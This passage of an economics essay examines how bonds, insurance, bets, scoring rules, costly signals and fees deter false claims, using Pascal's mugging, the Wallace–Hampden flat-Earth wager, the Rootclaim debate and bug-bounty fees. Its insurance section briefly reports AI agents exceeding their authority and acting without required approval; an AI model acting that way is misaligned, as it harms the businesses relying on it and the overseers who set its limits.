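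The proof also assumes that the verifier never errs. If it catches only 80% of misconduct, S + V must exceed 125 to deter a theft of 100. The insurer can still protect customers by refusing to cover suspicious agents and by watching the ones it covers. But it has better access to the evidence than customers do, and it loses money if that evidence supports a claim.

### Commercial insurance for AI agents

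Commercial insurers now sell cover to businesses that use AI agents. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a policy that the insurer Cowbell launched in November 2026 for small and medium-sized American businesses. The policy covers cases where an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces inaccurate output. In one of Cowbell's examples, an agent misreads approval records and pays for canceled orders, and the business can't recover all the money because a supplier goes bankrupt. In another, a bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns with outdated rates, and the clients sue for the resulting penalties.

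The policy can cover the business's own losses and claims that customers bring against it. To collect on such a claim, a customer generally has to establish that the business owes him money, which is harder than collecting a bond that pays out when a notary counts no coins. Liability policies also ordinarily exclude fraud by the policyholder. A certificate of insurance may therefore reassure a target that an honest company can pay for its agent's mistakes, but it's poor evidence that the company's offer is honest. A surety bond is more useful here because the surety normally has to pay even if the company defaulted on purpose.

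Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, outside the usual state licensing system, so state guaranty funds generally won't pay claims if the insurer fails. The policy may cover fines and punitive damages where the law allows. This coverage helps the insured business but weakens penalties that courts and regulators impose partly to deter misconduct.

Other companies combine insurance with testing or supervision. Klaimee, a startup, sets its price after asking 30 questions about how a company governs its agent and running more than 100 tests on the agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) pairs its insurance with a safety standard that auditors can check, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor plans to monitor its clients' agents, block bad actions and back the remaining risk with its own money.

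The market is still small. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that standalone AI policies cover up to $50 million, a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest companies will need. Trout works for AIUC, which benefits if companies buy more insurance. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and several large insurers have filed exclusions of their own. Many older policies don't mention AI, so a business may not learn whether it is covered until after a dispute. Rooprai and Saini (2026) report in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are revising their cyber policies. It is unclear whether an autonomous agent counts as an attacker under the usual definitions.

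### Careless customers and shared failures

Insurance can make honest businesses less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a company could spend 3 to have a person approve its agent's payments, which would cut its expected losses from 10 to 4. Without insurance, the company would save 6 by spending 3. With full insurance at a fixed premium, it would save nothing, so it won't hire the person. It will do so only if it bears more than half of each loss, or if the insurer can verify the precaution and lower the premium by more than 3.

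Charging a single premium for all agents also drives away the safest customers, because they end up paying for the riskier ones. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* estimates that companies using agents for document processing and web automation would subsidize those using agents for financial operations by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode.

Even an insurer that prices each customer's risk correctly can fail if many agents make the same mistake. Suppose it covers 100 agents, each with a 1% chance of causing a loss this year, and has enough money to pay four claims. If the agents fail independently, the insurer runs short about once in 290 years. If they all use the same model and fail together, it runs short about once in 100 years and leaves 96 of the 100 claims unpaid. The expected loss is the same in both cases, so a target can't tell them apart from a premium that reflects only the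 expected loss.

This is a realistic concern, because three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models behind more than 80% of business use. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model for now and handle them separately. That protects the insurer's solvency but leaves customers without cover for the largest failures. They add that without good logs, it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the company's own settings caused a loss, so an exclusion can move the uncertainty into the claims process. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, proposes combining several types of policy, including performance warranties, with explicit rules for dividing losses among them.

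### Claims with no history

Insurers usually estimate risk from past losses, but AI agents change too quickly for this to work well. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, so last year's losses may be of little use in estimating the risk from this year's agents. They recommend using regular tests instead.

Tests can replace only part of the missing history. An agent that fails 3% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing 100 independent tests, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a failure rate that would be expensive to insure. Tests also need a defined task. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) applies its pricing method only to work with specified tasks and permissions, and excludes agents that create new goals as they go.

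An extravagant offer may have no precedent. An insurer would have no records of earlier Operators of the Seventh Dimension, and it couldn't test the mugger's powers on a hundred smaller miracles unless he agreed to perform them. It could still cover Pascal's payment, because its loss would be limited to 12.5 however large the promised reward. If it thought the claim almost certainly false, it would charge at least 10 for this cover, which would leave a lying mugger with nothing to gain.

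An inventor with a genuinely new machine might receive the same quote, or none. A refusal is strong evidence against a claim if the insurer investigated it and found a problem, but almost no evidence if the insurer refused because it had no way to investigate.

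## Bets

An inventor whose machine no insurer will cover can still bet on it against an investor who doubts him. If he wins, he takes both stakes, whereas an honest claimant who posts a bond only gets his own money back. The odds he accepts also give some indication of how strongly he believes his claim.

### What the odds reveal

Suppose the claimant stakes C and the target stakes T. A claimant who thinks his claim has probability p of being true expects to gain

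pT − (1 − p)C

which is positive when

p > C/(C + T)

The break-even credence is the mugger's stake divided by the total staked. If the mugger bets 90 livres against Pascal's 10 that 20,000 livres will arrive by noon, the break-even credence is 90/100, or 90%. The mugger should accept only if he thinks the chance is higher than that, and Pascal only if he thinks it is lower.

Five people made a bet of this kind about economic growth in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person would be at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more earlier. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it wouldn't. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms and gives the implied probability as 20%, which is 60/(60 + 240).

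That figure holds only if a dollar is equally useful whoever wins. After such rapid growth, most people would probably be richer, and an extra dollar might matter half as much to them. MacAskill's side would then need a credence above one third to make the bet worthwhile.

Accepting a bet shows only the minimum credence a claimant has, so a target can learn more by asking for longer odds. Suppose the mugger says he is 99.9% certain, and Pascal asks him to stake 200 livres to win 10. The mugger would break even at a credence of 95.2%, so at the certainty he claims, he would gain about 9.8 livres on average. If he refuses, either he is less certain than he says or something else about the bet deters him.

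The judge's mistakes also limit the odds an honest person should accept. The accurate judge from the earlier examples rules against 2% of true claims, so even a claimant who is certain the claim is true should refuse odds longer than 49 to 1. With the judge who catches 5% of lies and wrongly punishes 4% of honest claimants, an honest claimant wins 96% of the time and a liar 95%. Both would accept 10 to 1, so Pascal would learn nothing from their acceptance.

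Protecting a payment with a bet takes a larger stake than protecting it with a bond, because a liar who escapes detection also wins the target's stake. If Pascal pays 10 and stakes another 10, and the judge catches 80% of lies, the mugger must stake (10 + 0.2 × 10)/0.8 = 15 to remove the expected profit from lying. A bond of 12.5 would be enough. But the chance to win Pascal's stake gives honest claimants a reason to accept the risk and the wait.

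### Innocent reasons to refuse

Immanuel Kant recommended betting as a test of conviction in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. He observed that a man who speaks with complete confidence may bet one ducat on his opinion, but when asked to bet ten, he will suddenly notice that he could be wrong. Merle (2025) argues in *Kant's wager* that refusing the bet proves that a person lacks firm belief, but accepting it doesn't prove that he has it. Merle is right about acceptance, since people also bet for fun or publicity. But refusing doesn't prove a lack of firm belief, because people with firm beliefs can have good reasons not to bet.

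One problem is risk aversion. Suppose the mugger owns 100 livres and values every doubling of his wealth equally. To stake 90 livres against 10, he needs a credence of about 96% that he will win, instead of the 90% a risk-neutral bettor would need. If he owned 1,000 livres, 90.5% would be enough. Pascal can reduce this problem by keeping the odds the same and shrinking the stakes, for example to 9 livres against 1.

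At long odds, the interest a bettor loses on his stake can also exceed his possible winnings. At 6% a year, locking up 90 livres for two years costs 10.8 livres, so nobody should do it to win 10, however certain he is. The stake could earn interest while the holder has it.

People who disapprove of gambling may still agree to post a bond, which returns only their own money, or to bet for charity. In one such bet, Moll will send his $40,000 stake to a charity of MacAskill's choice if MacAskill wins.

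A claimant may also worry that anyone willing to bet against him knows something he doesn't. If he is 95% sure of his claim, he should normally accept a bet that is worth taking when the chance of winning is at least 90%. But if he thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that his opponent knows for certain that the claim is false, his chance of winning falls to 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%, and he should refuse. The opponent can ease this worry by disclosing his evidence before they bet.

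A claimant who turns down small stakes, interest, a charitable bet and a bond has few innocent reasons left for refusing. Willingness to bet can also mislead. Kant wrote that he might bet everything he had that at least one of the visible planets was inhabited, if experience could settle the matter. Nobody could settle it at the time, so he risked nothing by writing that. An offer to bet on a claim that nobody can settle is weak evidence of confidence.

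### Proper scoring rules

The target can ask the claimant for a probability and make the claimant's loss depend on the answer, instead of offering several bets to find the odds the claimant will accept. A proper scoring rule sets the losses so that an honest answer minimizes the claimant's average loss. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a well-known example in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

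Suppose the claimant deposits 100 and reports a probability r. He loses 100(1 − r)² if the claim proves true and 100r² if it proves false. If his real credence is p, his expected loss is

100[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)]

He can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when r equals p. Someone who is 70% sure loses 21 on average by reporting 70%, 25 by reporting 90%, and 30 by reporting 100%. A simpler rule that charged him in proportion to his error would encourage exaggeration, because he would lose 42 on average by reporting 70% and only 30 by reporting 100%.

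The rule assumes the claimant gains nothing from being believed. Exaggerating from 70% to 100% costs him 9 on average, so he will do it if the target would pay him 10 more. The rule also barely penalizes reporting one tiny probability instead of another. Someone whose real credence is 1 in 10 quadrillion, the figure Pascal gave the mugger, would lose an extra 0.0001 on average by reporting 1 in 1,000. Multiplied by an extravagant reward, the difference between those two probabilities would decide whether Pascal gives up his wallet.

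### Wallace against Hampden

In January 1870, John Hampden, who believed the Earth was flat, advertised a bet of up to £500 that no one could show a referee a convex railway, canal or lake. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace accepted. Each man deposited £500 with John Henry Walsh, the editor of *The Field*. The *Law Gazette* puts £500 then at about £75,000 in today's money.

That March, they tested the claim on a straight six-mile stretch of the Old Bedford canal in Norfolk. Wallace writes in his autobiography that he placed a telescope on one bridge, a black band on another and a disc on a pole halfway between them, all at the same height above the water. The disc would cover the band if the water was flat, and would appear about five feet too high if it curved as expected. Hampden and his referee, William Carpenter, had already approved a diagram of both outcomes.

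The disc appeared above the band. Carpenter, who had written a book defending the flat Earth, signed a sketch of what he had seen but said it proved nothing because the telescope wasn't level. Wallace borrowed a surveyor's level, which also showed the curve. Carpenter looked through it, said the three points lay in a straight line, and jumped for joy. Hampden declined to look. Wallace's referee disagreed with Carpenter, so the decision passed to Walsh, who ruled for Wallace.

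Before paying Wallace, Walsh gave Hampden a chance to object. Hampden demanded his £500 back, but Walsh paid Wallace anyway. An Act of 1845 had made all wagers void, and earlier courts had held that a loser could reclaim his own deposit at any time before the stakeholder paid it out. The Queen's Bench Division therefore ruled for Hampden in *Hampden v. Walsh* in January 1876. Walsh's lawyers argued that the agreement was a scientific experiment and not a wager. The judges rejected this and added that Hampden could have canceled Walsh's authority to pay even if it had been an experiment, so calling the deposit a bond would not have stopped him from reclaiming it.

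Wallace had agreed to cover Walsh's losses, so he had to pay the £500 and the costs of the case. Hampden already owed Wallace £687 in damages and costs for libel, but had moved his property out of reach. Wallace set this debt against what he had to pay and settled for £277. With his other legal expenses, he lost considerably more than the £500 he had won.

The Gambling Act 2005 repealed the 1845 rule in Great Britain, but the case still shows that, before handing over any money, the parties should agree on a holder whose instructions neither of them can cancel alone and who will pay as soon as the judge rules. It also shows that a stake can do little about sincere error. Hampden risked £500, lost, and spent the next 15 years insisting that Wallace had cheated him.

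### The Rootclaim debate

Wallace could check the disputed fact with a telescope, but nobody could observe the origin of COVID-19, so a bet on it had to rest on the opinion of judges. Rootclaim, founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, publishes probabilities for disputed questions and offers to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. It puts the probability that the virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan at 94%. Peter Miller, a programmer who thought the virus had spread naturally from animals, accepted the offer.

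Each side put $100,000 in escrow. They agreed on two judges with scientific training and paid them $5,000 each. The judges heard three long sessions of argument and wrote separate decisions. Both ruled for a natural origin, and Miller won the $100,000. Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the money was a large fraction of Miller's net worth, while Wilf had sold a company for $169 million. The same stake was therefore stronger evidence of Miller's confidence than of Wilf's.

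Under Rootclaim's rules, the two sides split the money if the judges disagree. Miller thought a fair-minded judge had an 80% chance of siding with him, so he put the chance of losing both votes at 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, if the votes were independent. But both judges watched the same debate, and a poor performance could have cost him both votes. If the judges were certain to vote alike, his chance of losing both votes would have been 20%. His expected gain, before expenses, would have been $60,000 either way.

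Miller's estimate was about what the judges would decide, not what happened in Wuhan. A bettor who is 94% sure of a fact could accept odds of more than 15 to 1 if the judge were perfect, but Rootclaim, which acknowledges that judges make mistakes, offers even odds. Wilf conceded during the debate that Miller knew more about the subject, but he did not change his mind about the virus, and Rootclaim raised its probability of a laboratory leak. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, blamed the loss partly on his side's use of moderate probabilities against Miller's extreme ones.

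Rootclaim says it makes challengers risk money too because, if entry were free, a challenger with only a 5% chance of winning through a judge's mistake would expect to gain $5,000. If he had to stake $100,000 of his own, he would expect to lose $90,000. To protect itself against hidden knowledge, Rootclaim asks challengers to share new evidence in advance and pays $1,000 for evidence that makes it withdraw a challenge. It also lets challengers pool their money, and will lower the stakes to $10,000 for people already active in the public debate.

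Agreeing on judges can be the hardest part. Wilf had also accepted a challenge from Steve Kirsch, a wealthy opponent of vaccines, but when Alexander wrote his account, they had spent a year trying to choose judges. A claimant can therefore accept a bet in public and avoid it by rejecting every judge. The target should ask the claimant to name acceptable judges before giving him any credit for agreeing to bet.

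### Betting on the end of the world

Yudkowsky, whose blog post gave Pascal's mugging its name, fears that AI will destroy humanity. The economist Bryan Caplan considers this fanciful. If they had made an ordinary bet, Yudkowsky could never have collected his winnings, because everyone would have been dead.

Someone who bets that the world will end cannot collect after winning, so in January 2017 Caplan and Yudkowsky had the skeptic pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by January 1, 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface then. The bet remains open.

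It looks like a bet at even odds, but it is also a 13-year loan. If r is the annual interest rate after inflation, Yudkowsky gains on average only if he puts the probability of doom above

1 − (1 + r)¹³/2

At an interest rate of zero, that is 50%. At 2%, it is about 35%, and at 5.5% it is roughly zero, because $100 would double by 2030 anyway. Caplan therefore sees it mainly as a bet on interest rates. Yudkowsky said the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong opinion. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, so he wanted Caplan to bet on human survival.

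*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announced a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and must repay $500, adjusted for inflation, by the same date. This time the money doubles in less than four years, a return of more than 18% a year. At an interest rate of 2%, Colbourn can expect to gain only if he thinks the world has at least a 46% chance of ending by then, so his acceptance is better evidence of what he believes.

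Because the skeptic pays first, he bears the risk of default, and someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment. Caplan could ask Yudkowsky to put the $200 in escrow, but Yudkowsky would then be locking up $200 to receive $100, and would have less to spend before the end than if he hadn't bet. The design therefore depends on the pessimist's reputation, or on wealth that he can pledge and still use.

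### Making the claimant pay first

The person who couldn't collect later should be paid first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 for a promise of $200 because Yudkowsky couldn't collect after the end of the world. Bostrom's mugger began by asking Pascal for his wallet in return for double its contents the next day. If Pascal copied Caplan and paid first, he would lose the wallet, because he couldn't collect from a mugger who had vanished, so the mugger should pay Pascal first.

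Suppose the mugger gives Pascal 10 livres tonight. If the 20,000 livres arrive, Pascal returns 11 and hands over the 10 in his wallet. If they don't, he keeps the mugger's money. With the accurate judge, a liar expects to gain

0.2 × (11 + 10) − 10 = −5.8

An honest mugger who spends 2 on delivery expects to gain 0.98 × 21 − 10 − 2 ≈ 8.6, apart from the cost of waiting.

This arrangement combines escrow with a bond that the target holds. Pascal keeps the money until the reward arrives, so he needs no deadline. If the mugger keeps asking for another week, only the mugger loses by the delay.

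Pascal might offer far more interest, since he would be repaying the mugger out of 20,000 livres. But the judge misses one lie in five, so a lying mugger could expect to profit if Pascal promised to return more than 40 livres. It is safer to let the mugger deduct his repayment from the reward, as a genuine lottery could deduct its fee from the prize. The mugger could pay 10 livres tonight and bring 10,000 tomorrow instead of 20,000, keeping the rest as interest. However much interest Pascal allows in this way, it costs him nothing if the claim is false.

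Deducting the repayment also answers a mugger who objects that Pascal might refuse to return the money, because the mugger would already have it. If an honest claimant has no cash to pay first, a backer could advance it in return for a share of the interest.

### Hedges and secret side bets

All these stakes assume that the claimant loses money when the judge rules against him. He can avoid this by betting against himself elsewhere.

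Suppose the mugger posts a bond of 12.5 livres to obtain Pascal's 10. The judge catches 80% of lies, so a lying mugger expects to break even, leaving aside the cost of capital. An innkeeper hears about the bond and becomes just over 90% sure that the mugger is honest. Through a friend, the mugger stakes 2 livres against the innkeeper's 18 that the judge will find the claim false. If the judge does so, the mugger loses the bond but wins 18. If the lie succeeds, he recovers the bond and loses 2. Including Pascal's payment, his expected gain is

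10 + 0.8 × (18 − 12.5) − 0.2 × 2 = 14

The bond has made the lie more profitable, because it persuaded the innkeeper to offer generous odds. A bond of 30 would deter the mugger again, but only if he couldn't enlarge the side bet. A claimant who could deliver may also fail on purpose if he would gain more by failing. Paying Pascal in advance doesn't prevent this, since the mugger can hedge that payment with a side bet too.

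Some hedges are honest. Someone who bets against rapid economic growth might also own shares in AI companies, which could rise enough to cover his loss if growth came. But his bet would then reveal less about his beliefs, because it would partly be insurance for his investments.

A target can require the claimant to disclose any related bets and forfeit a further sum if he conceals one, although a side bet placed through a friend is hard to discover. Hedging is easier when many strangers will bet on the same question, as in a public prediction market. Traders may also be able to manipulate such a market. Fewer people will bet on whether a particular man will bring coins to a particular house by noon. The target can also choose a stake that winnings can't easily replace, such as the mugger's family heirloom, and keep the terms private until the judge has ruled, so that outsiders don't hear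 about the bond.

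## Costly signals and fees that honest parties also pay

A bond costs an honest claimant little, because he expects to get it back. A claimant can also try to show he is serious by spending money he will never recover. A company might rent an expensive office, or the mugger might burn 5 livres in front of Pascal. Such costly signals require no notary to hold a deposit or judge to rule on the claim, but honest claimants lose the money too.

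### Signals that cost honest people less

Burning 5 livres costs the mugger the same whether or not he has magical powers. If burning the money persuaded Pascal to hand over 10 livres, a liar would gain 5 and an honest mugger who spends 2 on delivery would gain 3. Both would burn the money, so Pascal could not tell them apart.

A signal can be informative if it costs less for people who have the quality the listener wants. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows this with a simple example. Some job applicants would produce 2 for an employer and others only 1, and the employer can't tell them apart. Education makes nobody more productive here, but y units of it cost the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

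Less productive applicants skip education if 2 − y\* is less than 1, so y\* must be above 1. More productive applicants get it if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1, so y\* must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. At 1.2, a more productive applicant pays 0.6 for education and keeps 1.4. A less productive applicant would keep only 0.8 if he got the education, so he skips it and takes a wage of 1. If education cost both groups y, no requirement would separate them, because it would have to be above 1 to keep less productive applicants out and below 1 to attract more productive ones.

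Even a signal that works can be wasteful. Raising the requirement from 1.2 to 1.8 costs each of the more productive applicants another 0.3 without sorting people any better. If half the applicants were more productive, an employer who ignored education would pay everyone 1.5, and both groups would be better off than with the signal. The more productive applicants can gain from the signal when they are rare. If they were one applicant in ten, they would earn 1.1 without it and keep 1.4 with it.

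Pascal could ask the mugger to fill the alley with gold coins. An Operator could do this at no cost, while a fraud could not afford it. But the coins would prove only that the mugger has the power to pay, because an Operator who intends to break his promise can conjure them as easily as one who intends to keep it.

### The peacock and the sparrow

A peacock's tail makes him easier for predators to see and probably slows his escape. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, suggested that peahens prefer long tails because of this handicap. A male who has survived with a long tail has passed a test that a weaker male would have failed, so he can't be bluffing. Zahavi later argued that signals in general are reliable because they are wasteful.

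Animals can signal honestly and lose almost nothing by it. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) illustrates this with a model in which an animal loses nothing by signaling any quality up to its real one, but dies if it exaggerates. Every animal then does best by signaling its true quality, so the penalty keeps signals honest even though no animal ever incurs it. The paper also adapts two standard models of costly signaling, without such an abrupt penalty, so that honest animals lose almost nothing.

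A real-life example is the black bib of male sparrows, which signals fighting ability. A large bib is easy to grow, but other sparrows attack a weak bird that has one. Biologists disagree about how well real sparrows fit this account. The example still shows why it matters whether an audience can check a signal, since a sparrow can test a rival by starting a fight, but a peahen can't inspect a male's genes before she chooses him.

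Lachmann and colleagues expect people to use costly signals in one-time dealings, for claims that nobody can verify, and when a liar would gain more than he could expect to lose through punishment. All three conditions hold for the mugger in Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging". The last two would no longer hold if he promised coins by noon and left a gold ring with a notary, to be forfeited if the coins didn't arrive.

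Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026), in *A general signalling theory*, reject the handicap principle altogether. They argue that honesty depends on whether an animal would lose more than it gained by deceiving, and that decades of research have produced no clear evidence that costlier signals are more reliable. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, which reports an experiment with human participants, supports their view. Changing how a signal's costs and benefits differed between strong and weak senders affected honesty much more than changing the signal's cost to honest senders.

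Like the sparrow's bib, a conditional stake penalizes mainly liars. With the accurate judge from the earlier examples, a stake of about 12.3 deters a liar who would receive 10. An honest claimant expects to lose 2% of the stake through the judge's mistakes and 1% through the cost of capital, or about 0.37 in total. If Pascal instead required every claimant to burn money, he would have to demand 10 to deter the same liar. An honest mugger who receives 10, burns 10 and spends 2 on delivery would lose 2, so he would leave as well.

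A judge's mistakes reduce this advantage, and so do a sparrow's. Lachmann and colleagues point out that honest birds get into harmful fights if other birds often misread their bibs.

Penalties for lying also encourage people to speak in ways they can later disown. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, gives the example of reposting on social media, which takes almost no effort and lets someone who has spread a falsehood say that he never endorsed it. A claimant with a stake at risk has the same reason to be vague, so the target should insist on exact wording before accepting the stake.

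### Paying with computing time

A fee that everyone pays can still be useful when nobody is available to judge whether a claim is true. It also limits the number of attempts, because someone who makes a million claims pays a million times, even if he uses a new name for each.

Suppose one in a million recipients of a junk email sends $2,000. Each message earns the sender 0.2 cents on average, so he profits as long as sending it costs less than that. A fee of 1 cent per message would make him lose money, while someone who writes ten personal emails a day would pay 10 cents a day.

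Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992) that senders spend computing time on each message. The sender's computer must solve a puzzle that depends on the message and takes moderate work to solve but very little to check. Adam Back's Hashcash, introduced in 1997, is a well-known system of this kind. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address and the date with one number after another until the hash of the combination begins with 20 binary zeros. This takes about a million (2²⁰) tries on average, and the recipient's computer can check the resulting stamp with a single hash. A spammer can't reuse the stamp for other people because it contains the recipient's address.

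A computer that makes a million tries a second can stamp about 82,000 messages a day, far more than a person would write but few for a spammer. Nobody has to handle money or decide whether a message is honest. But the work is wasted, and spammers can use other people's computers to do it. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated that puzzles hard enough to stop spammers would also unacceptably burden many legitimate senders.

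### Attention bonds

Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed a refundable alternative in *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (2004), before Van Alstyne's work on truth warrants. Before emailing someone, a stranger deposits a bond in an amount the recipient has chosen. After reading the message, the recipient can keep the bond or return it. Friends and other approved senders don't need a bond.

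The sender usually knows more than the recipient about what an unopened message contains. A sender who expects the recipient to welcome the message risks little by posting the bond, while a spammer expects to lose most of his bonds.

Loder and colleagues argue that a bond the recipient can keep can work better than a perfect spam filter. Suppose an advertisement wastes 10 cents' worth of the recipient's time but is worth 50 cents to the advertiser. A perfect filter would block it. With a bond of 20 cents, the recipient can read the advertisement, keep the bond and gain 10 cents overall, while the advertiser still gains 30 cents.

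The recipient decides whether the sender forfeits the bond and also receives the forfeited money, so he can keep every bond and turn it into a fee. This would be dangerous with a large stake, but it does limited damage with a bond of a few cents, because a sender with something valuable to say can afford to lose it.

The recipient of an attention bond decides whether to return it by whether he was glad to get the message, not whether the message was true. Someone who believes he has won a £30,000 lottery will return the sender's bond. The bond therefore pays people for their time but doesn't protect them from a convincing lie, unless they can wait until the prize is due before deciding.

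### Fees for reporting security flaws

Many companies and software projects run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find security flaws. Writing a bad report used to take some work. Language models have removed most of that work, but engineers still have to check the reports. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of the reports curl had received that year described real vulnerabilities. Curl stopped paying for reports in early 2026, according to *Closing the ZCG Vulnerability Bounty Program*, an announcement on a forum for the cryptocurrency Zcash.

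Several large bug bounty programs restricted reports in 2026 without charging for them. GitHub split its program into a public and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Apple limited the number of open reports (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source program and plans an update in early 2027. It explained that "the vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (Martin, 2026, *Google stopped paying for tails*).

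Two blockchain programs charge a fee instead. The Ethereum Foundation makes reporters burn a small, non-refundable amount of ether, Ethereum's currency, before they can submit its form. The maximum reward ranges from $2,000 for a minor flaw to $1 million for a critical one, according to the foundation's *bug bounty* page.

In October 2026, Jump Crypto began charging 1 SOL, about $100, for each vulnerability report on Firedancer, its software for the Solana blockchain. 吳 (2026), in *AI垃圾訊息攪局 Jump Crypto對Firedancer漏洞報告開徵1 SOL提報費*, reports that the company burns the fee even if the report is valid. At an audit contest that spring, 162 researchers had submitted 809 reports that identified only 127 distinct issues, and the backlog had reached 299 reports. When Jump Crypto introduced the fee, it also temporarily doubled or tripled its rewards, up to a maximum of $300,000.

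A flat fee suits bug reports because the reward already depends on whether the report is true. With a $100 fee, someone whose report has probability p of earning a reward R gains pR − $100 on average, before subtracting the cost of their work. To come out ahead, they need p to be above 5% for a $2,000 reward, but only above 1 in 3,000 for a $300,000 reward, so the fee discourages modest false claims much more than spectacular ones.

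A program could fix this by charging 1% of the reward the reporter hopes for, so that at any reward level he would need at least a 1% chance of being paid to break even. Someone who had found a critical flaw would then have to pay $3,000 in advance, which some honest researchers could not afford.

People who have done nothing wrong also pay the fee. Nearly half the valid reports in the Firedancer contest were duplicates, and a researcher can't know whether someone else has already reported the same flaw. If he has an even chance of being first, he loses money on average unless the reward is above $200.

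In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Cohen proposes a deposit of perhaps $100, which the program would return to anyone who made an earnest attempt, even if the report was wrong. If one earnest reporter in ten lost the deposit by mistake, it would cost earnest reporters $10 on average instead of the full $100. But someone has to decide what counts as earnest, and Cohen accepts that a plain fee may be necessary if those decisions cause too many arguments. He also warns that scammers could set up fake bounty programs to collect the money. Burning the money, as the Ethereum Foundation and Jump Crypto do, removes that incentive.

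A program can make researchers risk something without taking a deposit. One commenter on Cohen's post cites the audit platform Sherlock, which pays a researcher only if he has submitted at least two valid reports and more than 20% of his reports are valid. Someone with 3 valid reports out of 14 would lose his whole payout by submitting one more invalid report. Honest researchers need no savings to take part, and the possible loss grows with what they have earned.

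### Why a flat fee fails against an extravagant offer

Someone who accepts an extravagant offer pays before he knows whether it is true. Suppose a fraudster pays a fee f for each attempt and receives w with probability s. He gains on average

sw − f

so he will pay any fee below sw. An honest claimant who succeeds with probability h and spends c on delivery gains

h(w − c) − f

The fee keeps out fraudsters and admits honest claimants only if it lies between sw and h(w − c). If w is 10, c is 2, and targets accept 5% of false offers (s) and half of true ones (h), any fee between 0.5 and 4 works. But these acceptance rates assume that targets can already tell true offers from false ones fairly well. Pascal would hear the same words from a fraud and from a real Operator. If targets accept 5% of both kinds of offer, a fraudster will pay up to 0.5 and an honest claimant only up to 0.4, so a rising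 fee drives out honest claimants first.

If the target multiplies his credence by the size of the reward, as Pascal does, the fraudster can also raise s, the chance of acceptance, by promising more, and the fee stays the same. A fraudster who collected $34,500 from each victim, the average loss in the FBI's lottery and inheritance complaints, would still profit after paying a $1 fee per offer as long as more than one recipient in 34,500 fell for it.

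A fee can even increase a dishonest sender's profit if people treat it as evidence of sincerity. Suppose one recipient in 1,000 believes him when messages are free, so he earns an average of $34.50 per message. If a $5 fee per message doubles the share of recipients who believe him, he earns $69 − $5 = $64 per message.

A conditional stake doesn't require the target to estimate s. If the fraudster attaches a separate stake of B to each offer and can lose it only when someone accepts, he gains on average, before the cost of capital,

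s(w − qB)

This is zero at the familiar stake of w/q, however many recipients believe him.

### Cheaper messages and cheaper computation

Writing a persuasive letter used to carry an unconditional cost, even though nobody charged a fee. Suppose a fraudster had to spend $5 worth of time researching and writing each letter, and one recipient in 1,000 sent him $3,000. He would take in $3 per letter on average and lose $2 after costs, so he wouldn't bother. If an AI model writes an equally good letter for 1 cent, he makes an average profit of $2.99 per letter.

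A fee of $2.99 would remove this profit. An honest person who also lets a model write his letters would pay $3.00 in total, which is still less than the $5 he spent before. Someone who prefers to write his own would pay $7.99. If better models doubled the fraudster's success rate, the fee would have to rise to $5.99, and honest senders who use AI would pay more than they did before AI.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, likewise expect AI agents to make communication cheaper and markets more congested. Recipients can also use AI to read and sort messages, which reduces the need for a fee to protect their time. But sorting helps only when the recipient's model can recognize a bad claim. The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says AI agents find real bugs* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the foundation said AI agents were good at finding vulnerabilities, but that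 most of their findings were false positives, which people had to review.

Cheap computation has weakened Hashcash even more. A modern graphics card can test more than 10 billion hashes a second, enough for about 9,500 of the original 20-zero stamps. A spammer who rented one for $1 an hour would get roughly 34 million stamps in that hour. Requiring 33 zeros would slow the card to about one stamp a second, but a phone that tests 10 million hashes a second would need 14 minutes for each email. This reverses Spence's condition, because the signal is easiest for the professional spammer to produce. Puzzles limited by memory speed narrow the gap, since memory speed varies less between machines, but a fee in money avoids the problem.

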